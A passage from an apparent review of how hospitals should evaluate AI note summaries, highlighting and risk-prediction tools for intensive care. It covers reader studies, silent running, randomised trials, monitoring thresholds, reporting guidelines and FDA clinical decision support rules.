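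*Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test* (Hagland, 2026) reports that nurses at Children's Health in Dallas evaluated 117 AI summaries for children moving from surgery to the ICU. The nurses rated these above the surgeons' own summaries on seven of nine qualities, including thoroughness and usefulness. They did not rate them higher on accuracy or on being up to date, the two qualities a nurse receiving a child from the operating room needs most. The AI summaries spelled out abbreviations but took longer to read, and some passages made nurses wonder whether the surgeon had meant what the summary said.

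The Taiwanese result does not include this extra reading, because Chen and colleagues timed only the nurse who prepared the document. An extra minute of reading by the next nurse would cancel the time saved.

Other evaluations are mixed. AHRQ PSNet's *Developing and evaluating large language model-generated emergency medicine handoff notes* (2025) summarises a study in which generated notes for patients leaving the emergency department were more detailed than physicians' notes but scored slightly lower for usefulness and safety. Google's *Can AI save nurses millions of hours of paperwork?* describes a tool Google built with HCA Healthcare, a large US hospital company. Nurses at one hospital rated it 86% factual and 90% helpful. These are the developer's figures, and 86% is low for a document the next nurse uses to decide what to do.

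Checking AI output also changes nurses' work. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report by the AI Now Institute, describes a nurse who spends much of the shift correcting AI summaries and orders. The nurse is a fictional composite of real nurses' experiences, so the example doesn't show how common this complaint is.

### When predictions change the record

Staff may write differently once they know that software analyses their notes. In a survey reported in *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026), 65% of nursing professionals said they experienced behavioural tracking. The survey doesn't show that they changed their notes, but they would have reasons to. For example, a nurse who can't get a doctor to come might record extra vital signs to turn a patient's icon yellow. Gleason thinks this could be beneficial if it gives nurses an effective way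 to show worry. But if everyone did it for minor problems, the signal would lose its meaning.

CONCERN could also reinforce its own scores. A yellow icon may prompt a nurse to check the patient more often, and the extra entries then raise the score further. ICU transfer was one of the events the model learned to predict, so if a doctor transfers a patient because of a red icon, the prediction comes true. These effects did not cancel the benefit during the trial, but they make it harder to judge accuracy from records collected while staff can see the score.

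The same process could cause deaths when software predicts mortality. For example, the software might put the risk of death at 70% for each of 100 patients, when only 60 of them would die with full treatment. If teams and families stop treatment for ten of the other 40 because of the prediction, 70 patients die. The prediction then looks accurate, and a model retrained on these records will overestimate the risk in the same way.

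*From Sentiment to Signal* recommends predicting events that staff can't bring about by a decision, such as a sustained fall in blood pressure. That would help with transfers and treatments, which staff decide on. It doesn't solve the problem for deaths after a decision to limit treatment, because the records can't show who would otherwise have survived. A team discussing whether to limit treatment has good reason to form its own view before seeing a predicted risk.

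### Patients whose notes are different

Software that works from notes depends on what staff could learn and chose to write down. Six of the 21 note-content inputs in the pre-trial version of CONCERN are about pain. A patient who doesn't share a language with the nurse, and has no interpreter at night, may be in just as much pain but have less of it recorded. Note length can also matter. In ISeeU2, shorter notes lowered the predicted risk. If staff write less about patients they can't easily talk to, the software may underestimate those patients' risk.

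Judgemental wording is another possible source of error. CONCERN's inputs also include "violence gesture" and "communication problem". One nurse might write "combative" about a patient who pulls at an oxygen mask, while another writes "frightened and short of breath". A reader who sees only "combative" highlighted may think of sedation before oxygen. If staff use the harsher word more often for some groups, the software's output will differ for those patients even when their illness is the same.

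These mechanisms are plausible, but the evidence for unequal performance comes mostly from other kinds of data. In *On the Purpose of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*, Drudi, Matta and colleagues cite the finding that pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, are less accurate in patients with darker skin and can miss dangerously low levels. When a nurse writes down an inaccurate reading, the error enters the notes. Drudi and colleagues also describe an algorithm that used healthcare costs to estimate medical need. It rated Black patients as healthier than equally ill White patients because less money had been spent on them.

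The developers of CONCERN checked for racial disparities and adjusted the scores for demographic differences, which suggests they didn't trust the raw scores to be fair. Developers of highlighting software would need to do the same with recall. If software marks 80% of the relevant passages for nine patients in ten but only 40% for the tenth, and each patient has the same number of relevant passages, its overall recall is still 76%.

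### When a mark becomes an alert

ICU staff already work among alarms from monitors, ventilators and drug pumps. A highlight in a note doesn't add to this load until someone opens the note. If the highlight appears ten minutes after the resident has read the notes, the obvious remedy is for the software to send a message, which adds another alert.

To limit alert fatigue, CONCERN's developers aimed to show 2–3% of patients as red and 20–25% as yellow. On a 20-bed unit, that means four or five yellow patients at any time and a red one about half the time. The icons don't interrupt anyone, and Gleason considers this one of the system's strengths.

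Alerts that interrupt staff need a much stricter limit. Software that scores 20 patients every hour produces 480 scores a day. Suppose five of these come before a real deterioration and the software catches four. A false-alarm rate of 2% on the other 475 adds nine or ten false alerts, so fewer than a third of the alerts are right. *From Sentiment to Signal* recommends deciding first how many alerts staff can handle and then setting the threshold to match. It also recommends that the software issue no alert when its estimate is too uncertain. Both measures will cause the software to miss some patients, but staff can also miss patients when there are too many alerts. Drudi and colleagues give the example of a team that sees one false sepsis alert, caused by a faulty heart-rate signal, and ignores the next ten valid ones.

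Some of the benefit of annotation may be available without predictions. In *Challenges and Opportunities to Improve the Clinician Experience Reviewing Electronic Progress Notes* (2019), 23 residents each reviewed nine notes for each of four patients. They spent about 39% of their reading time scrolling. When every note began with the assessment and plan, they finished 1.9 minutes faster per patient than when the order of sections varied. Reordering sections also avoids adding alerts or marking the wrong sentence.

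### Nurses, physicians and pharmacists

Suppose a note contains the line "creatinine up to 2.4, vancomycin continues". A physician wants to know why the kidneys are failing. A pharmacist wants to know whether the dose of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys, is still safe, and a nurse wants to know whether to give the next dose. All three need the line, but the software should mark different text around it for each. The 2019 experiment found differences even among physicians: surgical residents gave past operations a high priority, and medical residents did not. The paper on the experiment also cites research in which pharmacists spent significant time searching notes, but few studies of marks and summaries include pharmacists.

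Separate marks for each profession would be more relevant, but they could leave the team without a shared view of the patient on rounds. For example, highlighting a nurse's concern only for other nurses would hide it from the physician who most needs to read it. CONCERN shows nurses and physicians the same colour because its developers wanted both to recognise a worrying patient. *From Sentiment to Signal* suggests estimating risk separately from nursing and medical notes, then showing staff where the two differ, because disagreement between a worried nurse and a reassured physician is a known warning sign that help will come too late. It advises against using the author's seniority as an input without a specific reason, because the model could learn the hospital's hierarchy instead of the patient's condition.

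## The evidence needed before clinical use

An ICU considering software that marks nursing notes for residents before morning rounds needs several kinds of evidence. Testing the software's precision on old notes wouldn't show whether residents overlook unmarked text, and an experiment with residents wouldn't show that many notes arrive after the software has run. It makes sense to collect the cheap and safe kinds of evidence first, because the hospital can then reject software that fails on old records before it affects any patient.

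| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written intended use | What would count as success | Whether the software achieves it |
| Reference labels | How far clinicians agree on what is relevant | Whether they share a blind spot |
| Tests on new records | Precision and recall for later patients, other hospitals and subgroups | How readers respond to the marks |
| Reader study | Effects on facts caught and decisions in a simulation | Effects on a busy unit |
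| Silent running | Errors and delays on live data | Effects on staff |
| Supervised launch | How staff use the marks, and unexpected problems | Whether care improves |
| Randomised trial | Whether care is better than without the marks | Whether the effect lasts or holds elsewhere |
| Monitoring | Whether performance has fallen | Whether the software ever helped |

### Deciding what the software is for

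In this example, the users are residents in an adult ICU who already know their patients. At 5:30 each morning, the software processes the last 24 hours of nursing notes and marks sentences that report a change the team may need to act on that day. Residents see the full notes, and they should not use the marks to decide that a patient is stable. The software is not intended for use with new patients or by doctors covering at night.

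These details determine which evidence is relevant. Good results with residents who know the patient would not show that the software works for night cover, because it leaves most of the patient's history unmarked. Since nurses may add notes after 5:30, the screen should show the time of the last note the software processed.

Writing down the intended use before any testing also stops a developer from changing the target afterwards. If the software is intended to mark the changes that residents need and it misses half of them, it has failed, even if its marks predict death well.

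### How far do clinicians agree?

Two experienced ICU nurses could label the same old notes independently, using written rules and seeing only what was in the record at 5:30. Suppose they read 1,000 sentences and each marks 100 as relevant, but only 70 of these are the same. They agree on 94% of sentences, counting the 870 that neither marked. That sounds impressive, but two people who each marked 100 sentences at random would agree on about 82%, because both would leave most sentences unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

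$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.94-0.82}{1-0.82}=0.67$$

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

The 70 shared sentences also indicate how well software can be expected to perform. Scored against the first nurse's labels, the second nurse would have a precision and a recall of 0.70. If a developer reports scores of 0.95 against one person's labels, the software may have learned that person's habits. In *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to report how many people labelled the data, how much of it was labelled by more than one person, how well they agreed and what experience they had. Without those details, a hospital can't interpret the precision and recall.

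A panel should separately identify critical facts, meaning those that could lead to harm the same day if nobody acts on them. "Coughing on thin liquids at 4:00" might be one for a patient who is about to start eating, since food could enter the lungs. Critical facts are rare, so overall recall can be high even if the software misses most of them.

### Later patients, other hospitals and subgroups

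Developers often divide old records at random into training and test sets, so both sets contain the same years, templates and authors. Training on earlier patients and testing on later ones is a better test. *Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk* did this with 94,458 ICU admissions from MIMIC-IV, using 2008 to 2016 for training, 2017 to 2019 for validation and 2020 to 2022 for the final test. Its model for predicting death had an AUROC of 0.829 in the final test. But every patient came from the same Boston hospital, so the test covers changes over time but not differences between hospitals.

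Nursing notes could differ greatly between hospitals. In some, nurses write mainly about what is abnormal, so many of their sentences may be worth marking. In others, nurses describe every body system on every shift, and software trained on the first style might mark far too much of their notes.

In the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a guideline for reporting prediction models, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) ask researchers to report results with confidence intervals for key subgroups, and any differences they examined between hospitals. For the nursing tool, useful subgroups would include patients who don't share a language with their nurse and patients with very long stays. Collins and colleagues also write that "There is no such thing as a validated prediction model." A test covers particular patients at a particular time, and hospitals and patients change.

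### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example of why local testing matters is a sepsis model that Epic supplied to hundreds of US hospitals. In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents. At the threshold they tested, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 stays in which the patient developed sepsis. Only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. Epic objected that the analysis left out the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model, but the need for tuning also supports local testing.

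In 2022, Epic revised the model and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own data before use. In 2024, Michigan researchers reported that the original version had an AUROC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded predictions made after clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, because much of the model's apparent accuracy had come from signs that staff were already acting.

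The nursing tool could fail in the same way. "Fever 39.2, team aware, cultures sent" is easy to mark, and most labellers would call it relevant, but the team has already responded. The developer should also report recall for critical facts that nobody had acted on by 5:30. That figure will probably be lower, but it is a better measure of whether the marks can change care.

### Why a safety claim needs 300 facts

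Suppose the developer claims that the software misses fewer than 1% of critical facts, and a test finds no misses. If the true miss rate were 1%, the software would mark each fact with a probability of 0.99, and would mark n independent facts in a row with a probability of 0.99^n. To support the claim with 95% confidence, this probability has to be no more than 5%:

$$0.99^n\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298.1$$

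The test therefore needs 299 critical facts with no misses, which people usually round to 300. With one miss it needs 473, and with two it needs 628. If a test of 50 facts has no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as 5.8%.

The calculation assumes that each fact is an independent test, but facts about one patient often come from the same nurse and template. If the software can't handle that template, it may miss all of them. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of facts per patient and ρ measures how similar the results are within a patient. With ten facts per patient and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the test needs about 570 facts from 57 patients. A claim about a subgroup requires 300 facts from that subgroup. If a fifth of the facts concern patients who don't share a language with their nurse, the test needs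 a total of about 1,500 facts to support a claim about those patients.

An account by the Duke Institute for Health Innovation shows why the unit of counting matters. Duke developed software that summarises notes for handovers between physicians in its cardiothoracic ICU, and reports checks on 8,924 outputs. That total is 97 cases × 23 measures × 4 runs, so it counts individual checks on 388 summaries. Of the outputs, 98.4% passed manual checks of factual accuracy. This is a good result, but 97 cases are a small sample of ICU care. Even if all 97 had been perfect, the share of cases with an error could still have been about 3%.

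No marking system tested so far comes close to missing only 1% of what readers need. LEMR left unmarked more than half of what physicians wanted, and CARE overlooked about a tenth of missing facts. The nursing tool might more realistically mark 80% of critical facts. If it did so in a test with 300 independent facts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 75% to 84%, which is precise enough for staff to know what to expect.

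### A reader study with planted errors

A reader study has residents work on similar cases with and without the marks. King and colleagues did this for LEMR but had no one grade the presentations made with the marks in place. The nursing tool needs a study that measures how much correct marks help residents and how much missing or wrong ones hurt them.

A study could ask 24 residents to each prepare for rounds on 16 past patients, using annotated notes for eight and unannotated notes for the other eight. Half of the residents would see a given patient's notes with annotations and half without, so that easy cases don't favour either condition. Because the intended users already know their patients, each resident would first read the record up to the previous morning, then receive the new notes.

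Each patient's notes would contain five facts that a panel of nurses and physicians agreed must be raised on rounds. The software's marks would cover four of them, and the researchers would deliberately leave the fifth unmarked, to match a recall of 80%. The unmarked fact should vary between readers, because any one fact might be harder to notice than the others. In half of the patients' notes, the researchers would also plant a wrong mark, for example on "new rash on chest" in a sentence copied from two nights earlier, although the rash has since gone.

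The error rate has to be realistic. If half of the software's marks are wrong, residents will soon stop trusting them, and the study will underestimate how much residents rely on software that is usually right. If errors are too rare, the study will need far more participants. The researchers should tell residents what the hospital would tell them in ordinary use, including the software's recall, but not which cases contain errors.

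The main outcomes would be:

- **Facts caught.** Clinicians who don't know whether the resident saw marks listen to a recording of each presentation and count the five facts.
- **Decisions changed.** Residents write orders for the day. The researchers record whether they hold the meal for the patient who coughs on liquids, and whether they stop a needed antibiotic because of the old rash.
- **Time.** The clock runs from opening the notes to being ready to present, including any time spent checking marks.
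- **Mental effort.** Residents fill in the NASA Task Load Index after each set of eight patients.

Suppose residents catch 60% of the facts in notes without marks. When a model marks 80% of the facts, they catch 85% of the marked facts and 45% of the unmarked ones. Their overall rate rises to 77%, but they miss more of the unmarked facts than before. The study should report the rates for marked and unmarked facts separately, because the overall rate doesn't show this loss.

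A study needs about 173 readings in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 45% for the unmarked facts. This design provides 192, since each of the 24 residents meets eight such facts with marks and eight without. It would probably need somewhat more, because readings by the same resident are not independent. The effect of the wrong marks would be less certain, because there would be only 96 readings in each condition.

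A good experimental result would justify further testing, but it would not show that the annotations help in the intensive care unit. Residents in an experiment know that someone is grading them, and they are not called away to emergencies such as a cardiac arrest.

### Silent running

Next, the hospital can run the software on live notes without showing staff the output. This exposes data problems that a test on old, complete records would miss. For example, notes that nurses save as drafts may reach the software hours late, or a new template may put every sentence into a field that the software doesn't process.

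Someone still has to read the notes to find what the software missed. Suppose one patient in four on a full 20-bed unit has a critical fact in their notes each morning. That makes five facts a day, so collecting 300 takes 60 days. Reviewers would have to read 1,200 sets of notes, which is 100 hours of work at five minutes each. Checking only the marked sentences would be much quicker, but it would measure only precision, not recall.

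During silent running, the hospital can also measure how much the marks could help. An observer on rounds can record which critical facts the team raises without the software. If the team raises 95 of every 100, even perfect marks could add only five. The software might still save time, but the case for it as a safety measure would be weak.

### A small supervised launch

If the results of the silent trial are good, a few residents on one unit can start to see the marks. Each morning, a clinician from the project compares the marks with the notes, and can switch the software off. This stage is meant to find problems that nobody thought to test for. For example, residents might print their notes in black and white and lose the colours, or stop opening notes that have no marks.

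DECIDE-AI, the reporting guideline for this stage, covers the early use of AI decision support on real patients. Researchers who follow it describe the users and their training, how often users agreed with the software, and their reasons when they did not. They also report errors, harm, and any changes to the working routine or the software during the study. A comparison group is optional because a small early study rarely has enough patients to prove a benefit. The guideline has no items on trust or on how understandable the output is, because its expert panel found no generally accepted way to measure either.

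The software behind Duke's handover summaries had passed its accuracy checks, but the launch revealed that physicians disliked receiving the summaries through a Microsoft Teams channel. DIHI reports that it is looking for another interface and pursuing integration with Epic's record system.

Few studies of ICU software seem to have reached this stage. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* reviewed research on one common reason for intensive care and found six eligible studies among 5,987 search results.

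### Randomising units or periods

A launch without a comparison group can't show whether care improved because of the marks, a new head nurse or a quieter month. A randomised trial can, but the usual method, randomising individual patients, works badly when the same staff treat everyone. A resident who sees "coughing on thin liquids" marked for one patient may start to look for swallowing problems in all patients, including the control group.

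Suppose the marks reduce the share of patients with an overlooked critical fact from 20% to 14%. If residents carry half of that benefit over to control patients, the control figure falls to 17%. The trial would measure a difference of 3 points instead of 6 and need nearly four times as many patients to detect it. Even a very large trial would underestimate the benefit, and it could also underestimate harm if residents who rely on the marks become less thorough with all their patients.

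Randomising whole units, as in the CONCERN trial, can avoid much of this, but patients on one unit resemble each other and share staff, so each adds less information. With ten units of 100 patients and an intracluster correlation (a measure of that resemblance) of 0.02, the design effect is 2.98, and 1,000 patients provide only as much information as about 340 independent ones.

Alternatively, each unit can switch the marks on and off for periods in random order, so that the trial compares the unit with itself. Habits can carry over from one period to the next, but the researchers can reduce this by leaving the first week of each period out of the analysis. If residents rotate every month, the periods could also match the rotations, so that most readers start without habits from the previous period, although the nurses and attendings would remain the same.

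Randomising clinicians makes sense when the trial measures outcomes in the clinicians themselves. FindATrial's *Intelligent LLM-assisted structured handoffs for inpatient hospitalists* describes a planned trial at the University of Pennsylvania that would randomise 90 general-medicine physicians to write handoffs with or without a generated draft, and measure their writing time and work exhaustion. In an ICU, the same method would make it hard to attribute patient outcomes to either group, because several residents may care for the same patient in a week.

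Death would be a poor main outcome for a trial of the nursing tool, because detecting a fall in mortality from 10% to 9.5% would require about 55,000 patients in each group, even with individual randomisation. A better outcome would be the share of critical facts that the team dealt with by noon, which the marks can affect more directly. Reviewers who don't know which periods had marks should judge whether each fact was dealt with, and should also count unnecessary treatments and tests.

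### Monitoring and switching off

Software that worked at launch can become less accurate when nurses adopt a new template or a supplier replaces the underlying language model. The hospital should therefore decide in advance what result will make it switch the marks off. Staff complaints may not reveal the problem, because staff can't easily report missing facts they never saw.

Suppose the software marked 80% of critical facts during silent running. Each month, reviewers read randomly chosen sets of notes, without seeing the marks, until they have found 40 critical facts, which takes about 160 sets or 13 hours. If recall is still 80%, the software will have missed eight of these facts on average. The hospital could switch it off if it has missed 14 or more. This would happen by chance in about 2% of months if recall were still 80%, and in about four months out of five if recall had dropped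 to 60%.

A limit of 12 would detect the drop sooner but cause more false alarms. Some events should stop the software regardless of the count, such as a mark on the wrong patient's note or evidence that a missing or wrong mark contributed to serious harm. After a change of template or model, the software should return to silent running until reviewers have rechecked it.

### What researchers should report

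Several guidelines list what a study has to disclose so that others can judge it:

| Guideline | Kind of study | Examples of what researchers should report |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Development or evaluation of a prediction model | Reasons for the sample size, missing data, results by subgroup |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Development or evaluation of a language model | Model version, prompts, dates of the texts, human oversight |
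| DECIDE-AI | Early use on real patients | Users' training, errors, changes to the software |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trial | How people and software interact, skills users need, analysis of errors |

The entry for CONSORT-AI is based on the description in *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a review of cancer treatment. The review also includes SPIRIT-AI, which covers the protocol researchers write before a trial starts.

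Studies of the nursing tool might need to follow several of these guidelines in turn. If the tool uses a language model, TRIPOD-LLM would apply. It has 50 subitems, 32 of which apply to every study. The model's version and the date of each test are especially useful to a hospital, because a supplier can change the model without renaming the product. Gallifant and colleagues also ask for the dates of the oldest and newest texts used in development and evaluation, which help a reader judge whether the test notes may have been in the model's training data.

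Following a reporting guideline makes a study easier to judge but doesn't make it good. Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI is not a tool for assessing quality. A developer could report every item fully for a test with only 12 patients. Reports are also often incomplete. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, a review of 23 studies of kidney medicine, found that researchers often omitted details of the model and prompts, and that few discussed fairness or how the software would work in practice.

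### Rating generated text: PDSQI-9 and IMPACT

If the nursing tool also wrote a short summary of the night, precision and recall for marks would not be enough to assess it. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presents PDSQI-9, a form on which clinicians rate whether a summary is accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct and free of stigmatising language, whether it cites its sources, and whether it brings the information together to support a plan.

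The researchers, some of whom worked at Epic, tested the form on 200 summaries of notes for patients about to visit a clinic. To vary the quality, they told the language models to make mistakes in some summaries, such as inventing or omitting facts. Seven physicians completed 779 ratings. The reliability of the average of several physicians' ratings was 0.867 on a scale from 0 to 1. If five raters contribute to the average, the reliability of a single rater is only about 0.57, so a hospital that has one physician rate each summary shouldn't expect the published reliability.

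The form clearly separated good summaries from bad ones, but the comparison was easy. The good ones came from GPT-4o with error-free instructions, and the bad ones from weaker models told to make errors. It is much harder to notice that an otherwise excellent summary leaves out one drug reaction. Junior physicians also took about 11 minutes per rating, for notes with a median of 2,971 words. The ICU stays in Galway that Urquhart and colleagues studied had five to twenty times as much text.

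*The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care* (Yeh, Shih and colleagues, 2026) lists six areas to assess: integration, mastery, precision, applicability, comprehensiveness and timeliness. These are divided into 21 items, such as whether the text acknowledges uncertainty and whether it puts urgent problems first. A panel of 58 people from 12 countries and regions reviewed the framework, and 42 of them voted on it. An item stayed if at least 70% of voters called it necessary and at least 80% called it relevant. "Next-step planning" got 29 votes as a necessary item, one fewer than it needed.

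The votes are evidence that specialists consider these items important, but Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that they have not linked scores to patient outcomes, so a high score is not evidence that the software improves care. The panel was less international than it sounds, since 25 of the 42 voters were from Taiwan. The 58 reviewers included only three ICU nurses, and no patients took part.

IMPACT is better suited to treatment advice than to marks on notes or summaries. Several of its items rate whether recommendations are specific and feasible, which doesn't apply to a highlighted sentence. Its accuracy item refers to established clinical evidence, and none of the 21 definitions explicitly requires raters to check statements against the patient's notes. A summary could therefore describe a plausible treatment that the patient never received and still score well on that item. To evaluate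 summaries, a hospital would also need PDSQI-9 or a direct check against the record.

### Registered trials in intensive care

Several ICU studies of language models are registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, the official US registry, but their records describe advice, summaries and written communication, not annotations within notes. The largest is a trial at community hospitals in Massachusetts. According to Syfrah (2025), which reproduces the registry record, researchers plan to randomise 1,000 ICU patients and send their admission data to ChatGPT-5. Doctors will see its suggested diagnoses and treatments for only half of them. Reviewers who don't know each patient's group will look for important errors in diagnosis or treatment during the first week. *Point-of-Care AI Assistance and Critical Care Outcomes*, another copy of the record, still listed the trial as not yet recruiting on 19 May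 2026, although it was due to start around the beginning of the year.

The outcome is well chosen, and running the model in the control group with its output hidden could show which errors it might have prevented. But the trial randomises individual patients, so doctors who treat both groups could apply what they learn from the model to patients in the control group.

A pilot at Seoul National University Hospital randomised work periods so that fifteen physicians used ChatGPT in some and worked without it in others. They then answered questionnaires on workload, confidence and usefulness. Tundra Space's *Generative AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support for Medical Intensive Care Unit Physicians* lists the pilot as completed in May 2026. The registered outcomes don't include errors or patients' health, so even very positive answers wouldn't show whether ChatGPT improves care.

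Researchers at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam planned to study an assistant that prepares rounds notes and finds passages in treatment protocols. They aimed to recruit 25 clinicians, with no control group, according to the record reproduced by Syfrah (2026). The main outcomes were staff ratings of whether the assistant is acceptable, appropriate and feasible. The researchers also planned to time note-writing before and after the assistant was introduced. The study was due to finish on 1 December 2026 but was listed as not yet recruiting when the record was last updated in March.

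Mayo Clinic's *A Study Of Vision-Language Model-Driven Real-Time Clinical Decision Support Framework* describes a study of patient summaries for clinicians in its remote ICU service and on hospital wards, but gives no recruitment status. Two smaller studies concern families. Tundra Space's *Evaluating the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Family Conversations* describes a study of GPT-4 summaries of conversations with relatives and lists it as recruiting. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial intelligence generated written communication for families of intensive care unit patients* describes a study with 27 participants and no control group.

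A trial in Pittsburgh may be more relevant to marks, although its record doesn't mention a language model. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Real-time NOMA Evaluation* lists it as enrolling, with a target of 3,000 ICU patients. Software looks for unusual treatment decisions in live records, and the researchers randomise whether its alerts are shown or hidden. An ICU clinician reviews each alert and contacts the treating clinician only if the alert seems relevant. A trial of the nursing tool could similarly generate marks for everyone but display them only in some periods.

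### How much evidence does a highlighter need?

Some would consider a randomised trial excessive for software that only colours text, because the full note stays on the screen and a resident can dismiss a bad mark in a second. Hospitals change note templates and screen layouts without trials, although these changes also affect what people read. Trials are also slow. The Massachusetts trial tests a model from 2025 and is due to finish in 2029, when hospitals are unlikely to choose that model. If every new version needed such a trial, hospitals would have only old software or none.

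The opposing argument is that marks are meant to steer attention, so they can do harm even when the text stays visible. Film readers missed more of the cancers that software had left unmarked, though they could see the entire image. Accuracy on old records isn't enough evidence either. LEMR's marks were far better than chance, yet physicians who saw them in place saved no time, and the Epic sepsis model had performed well in the developer's own tests. Software can also fail for one kind of patient without anyone noticing, whereas a template treats every patient the same way.

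The amount of evidence needed should depend on what the hospital expects staff to stop doing. If residents read the notes first and use the marks as a final check, the main risks are wasted time and wrong marks. A reader study, silent running and a closely watched launch would probably be enough, and the hospital could repeat the first two for a new version without running a new trial. If the hospital buys the software so that residents can read less, it is counting on them to skip unmarked text. The software should then be tested in a randomised trial that measures what residents overlook, even though it hides nothing on the screen.

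## Which rules apply and who is responsible

A hospital can choose how much testing to ask for, but if the software is legally a medical device, its maker must also meet device rules. In both the United States and the European Union, whether software is a device depends mainly on its intended use, meaning what the maker claims it is for. A product that colours words in a note can therefore be a device even if another product that colours the same words is not.

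### The four US criteria

In 2016, Congress took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) recounts. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, software is exempt if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory instrument or monitor.
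2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, about a patient or in general.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

The criteria are settled law, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it reads them in guidance, which binds neither companies nor courts. The current version, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January 2026. It made a minor correction to the 6 January version, which had replaced the 2022 guidance.

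In this guidance, FDA considers that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. FDA adds that automation bias, which it defines to include errors of commission and omission, increases when people must act urgently. The fourth criterion doesn't mention time, so a court could disagree with FDA. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that FDA had added conditions with no clear grounding in the statute. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that FDA issued the January revision without seeking public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size.

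Under the revised guidance, FDA is more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation. It does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This is an enforcement policy that FDA can change, not an exemption in law.

### Marking every mention of a drug

None of FDA's examples concerns marks inside notes, so applying the guidance to them takes some judgement. The easiest case is software that colours "vancomycin" wherever it appears. It makes no recommendations, and a reader can check each mark by looking at the word, which is quick enough that time pressure matters little. FDA does not count software that only displays or prints medical records as decision support. Even if searching for a word goes beyond display, the software would probably meet the four criteria.

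A tool that marks "vancomycin" only when the patient's kidneys are failing is closer to a warning, but it can still be exempt. FDA's examples of exempt software include drug allergy notices and a flag for low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug. The maker would have to tell readers what triggers the mark and where the rule comes from.

### Marking text that predicts death

FDA gives two examples of software that predicts death. It does not intend to enforce device rules on software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, for use in planning before the operation. But it would regulate software as a device if the software predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care.

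A commercial version of ISeeU2 would fall between the two. It uses nursing notes instead of live measurements, but it concerns patients who may die within days. It would almost certainly count as a device if the maker sold it to help staff decide whom to treat more aggressively that night. If the maker sold it for an unhurried weekly review, its status would depend on whether readers could check the basis for its output.

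ISeeU2 partly addresses FDA's fourth criterion by colouring the words that influenced its prediction. In one of FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails that criterion partly because readers can't see which variables influenced the suggestion. However, FDA also expects recommendations to rest on inputs that don't omit material information, and recommends that software flag missing data. ISeeU2 drops everything beyond 500 words without notice and counts invisible padding as evidence of survival, so the coloured words show only part of the basis for its prediction.

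The maker could hide the predicted risk and advertise the marks as "important passages". That might improve its legal position, since the product would no longer openly predict anything. But the marks would still come from a model that predicts death, and the maker would need new evidence that the marked passages are relevant to readers.

### Ranking patients for urgent review

Software that ranks patients for urgent review is the clearest case of a device. FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses a patient's information to detect sepsis and raises an alert, and software that uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to detect deterioration. The second also fails the first criterion, because FDA treats repeated readings as a pattern even when they come from the health record.

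A ranking of patients based only on notes would not be exempt from device regulation. In another example, FDA classifies a stroke-triage program as a device because its output is specific and time-critical: it uses a radiologist's reported findings to indicate whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke centre. Adding links to the source notes would not exempt the ranking, since a doctor with 20 patients to see can't read the evidence behind the whole order before choosing whom to see first. A list of patients whose long-term prescriptions a pharmacist should review this month would have a much better chance of exemption.

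The nursing tool from the previous section is harder to classify. It marks changes that may need action the same day, which is less urgent than a sepsis alarm. But in FDA's examples of exempt software, the user has enough time to understand the basis for the software's output, and residents have little time for each patient before rounds. The tool's maker would be wise to ask FDA before relying on the exemption.

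The fourth criterion also fails to cover omissions, whatever kind of mark the software uses. It requires that a professional be able to review the basis for the software's recommendations. A reader can check why a sentence is yellow, but if the software overlooks a drug reaction, there is no mark to check. FDA's definition of automation bias includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt, yet software could follow most of the agency's advice on disclosure and still cause this error.

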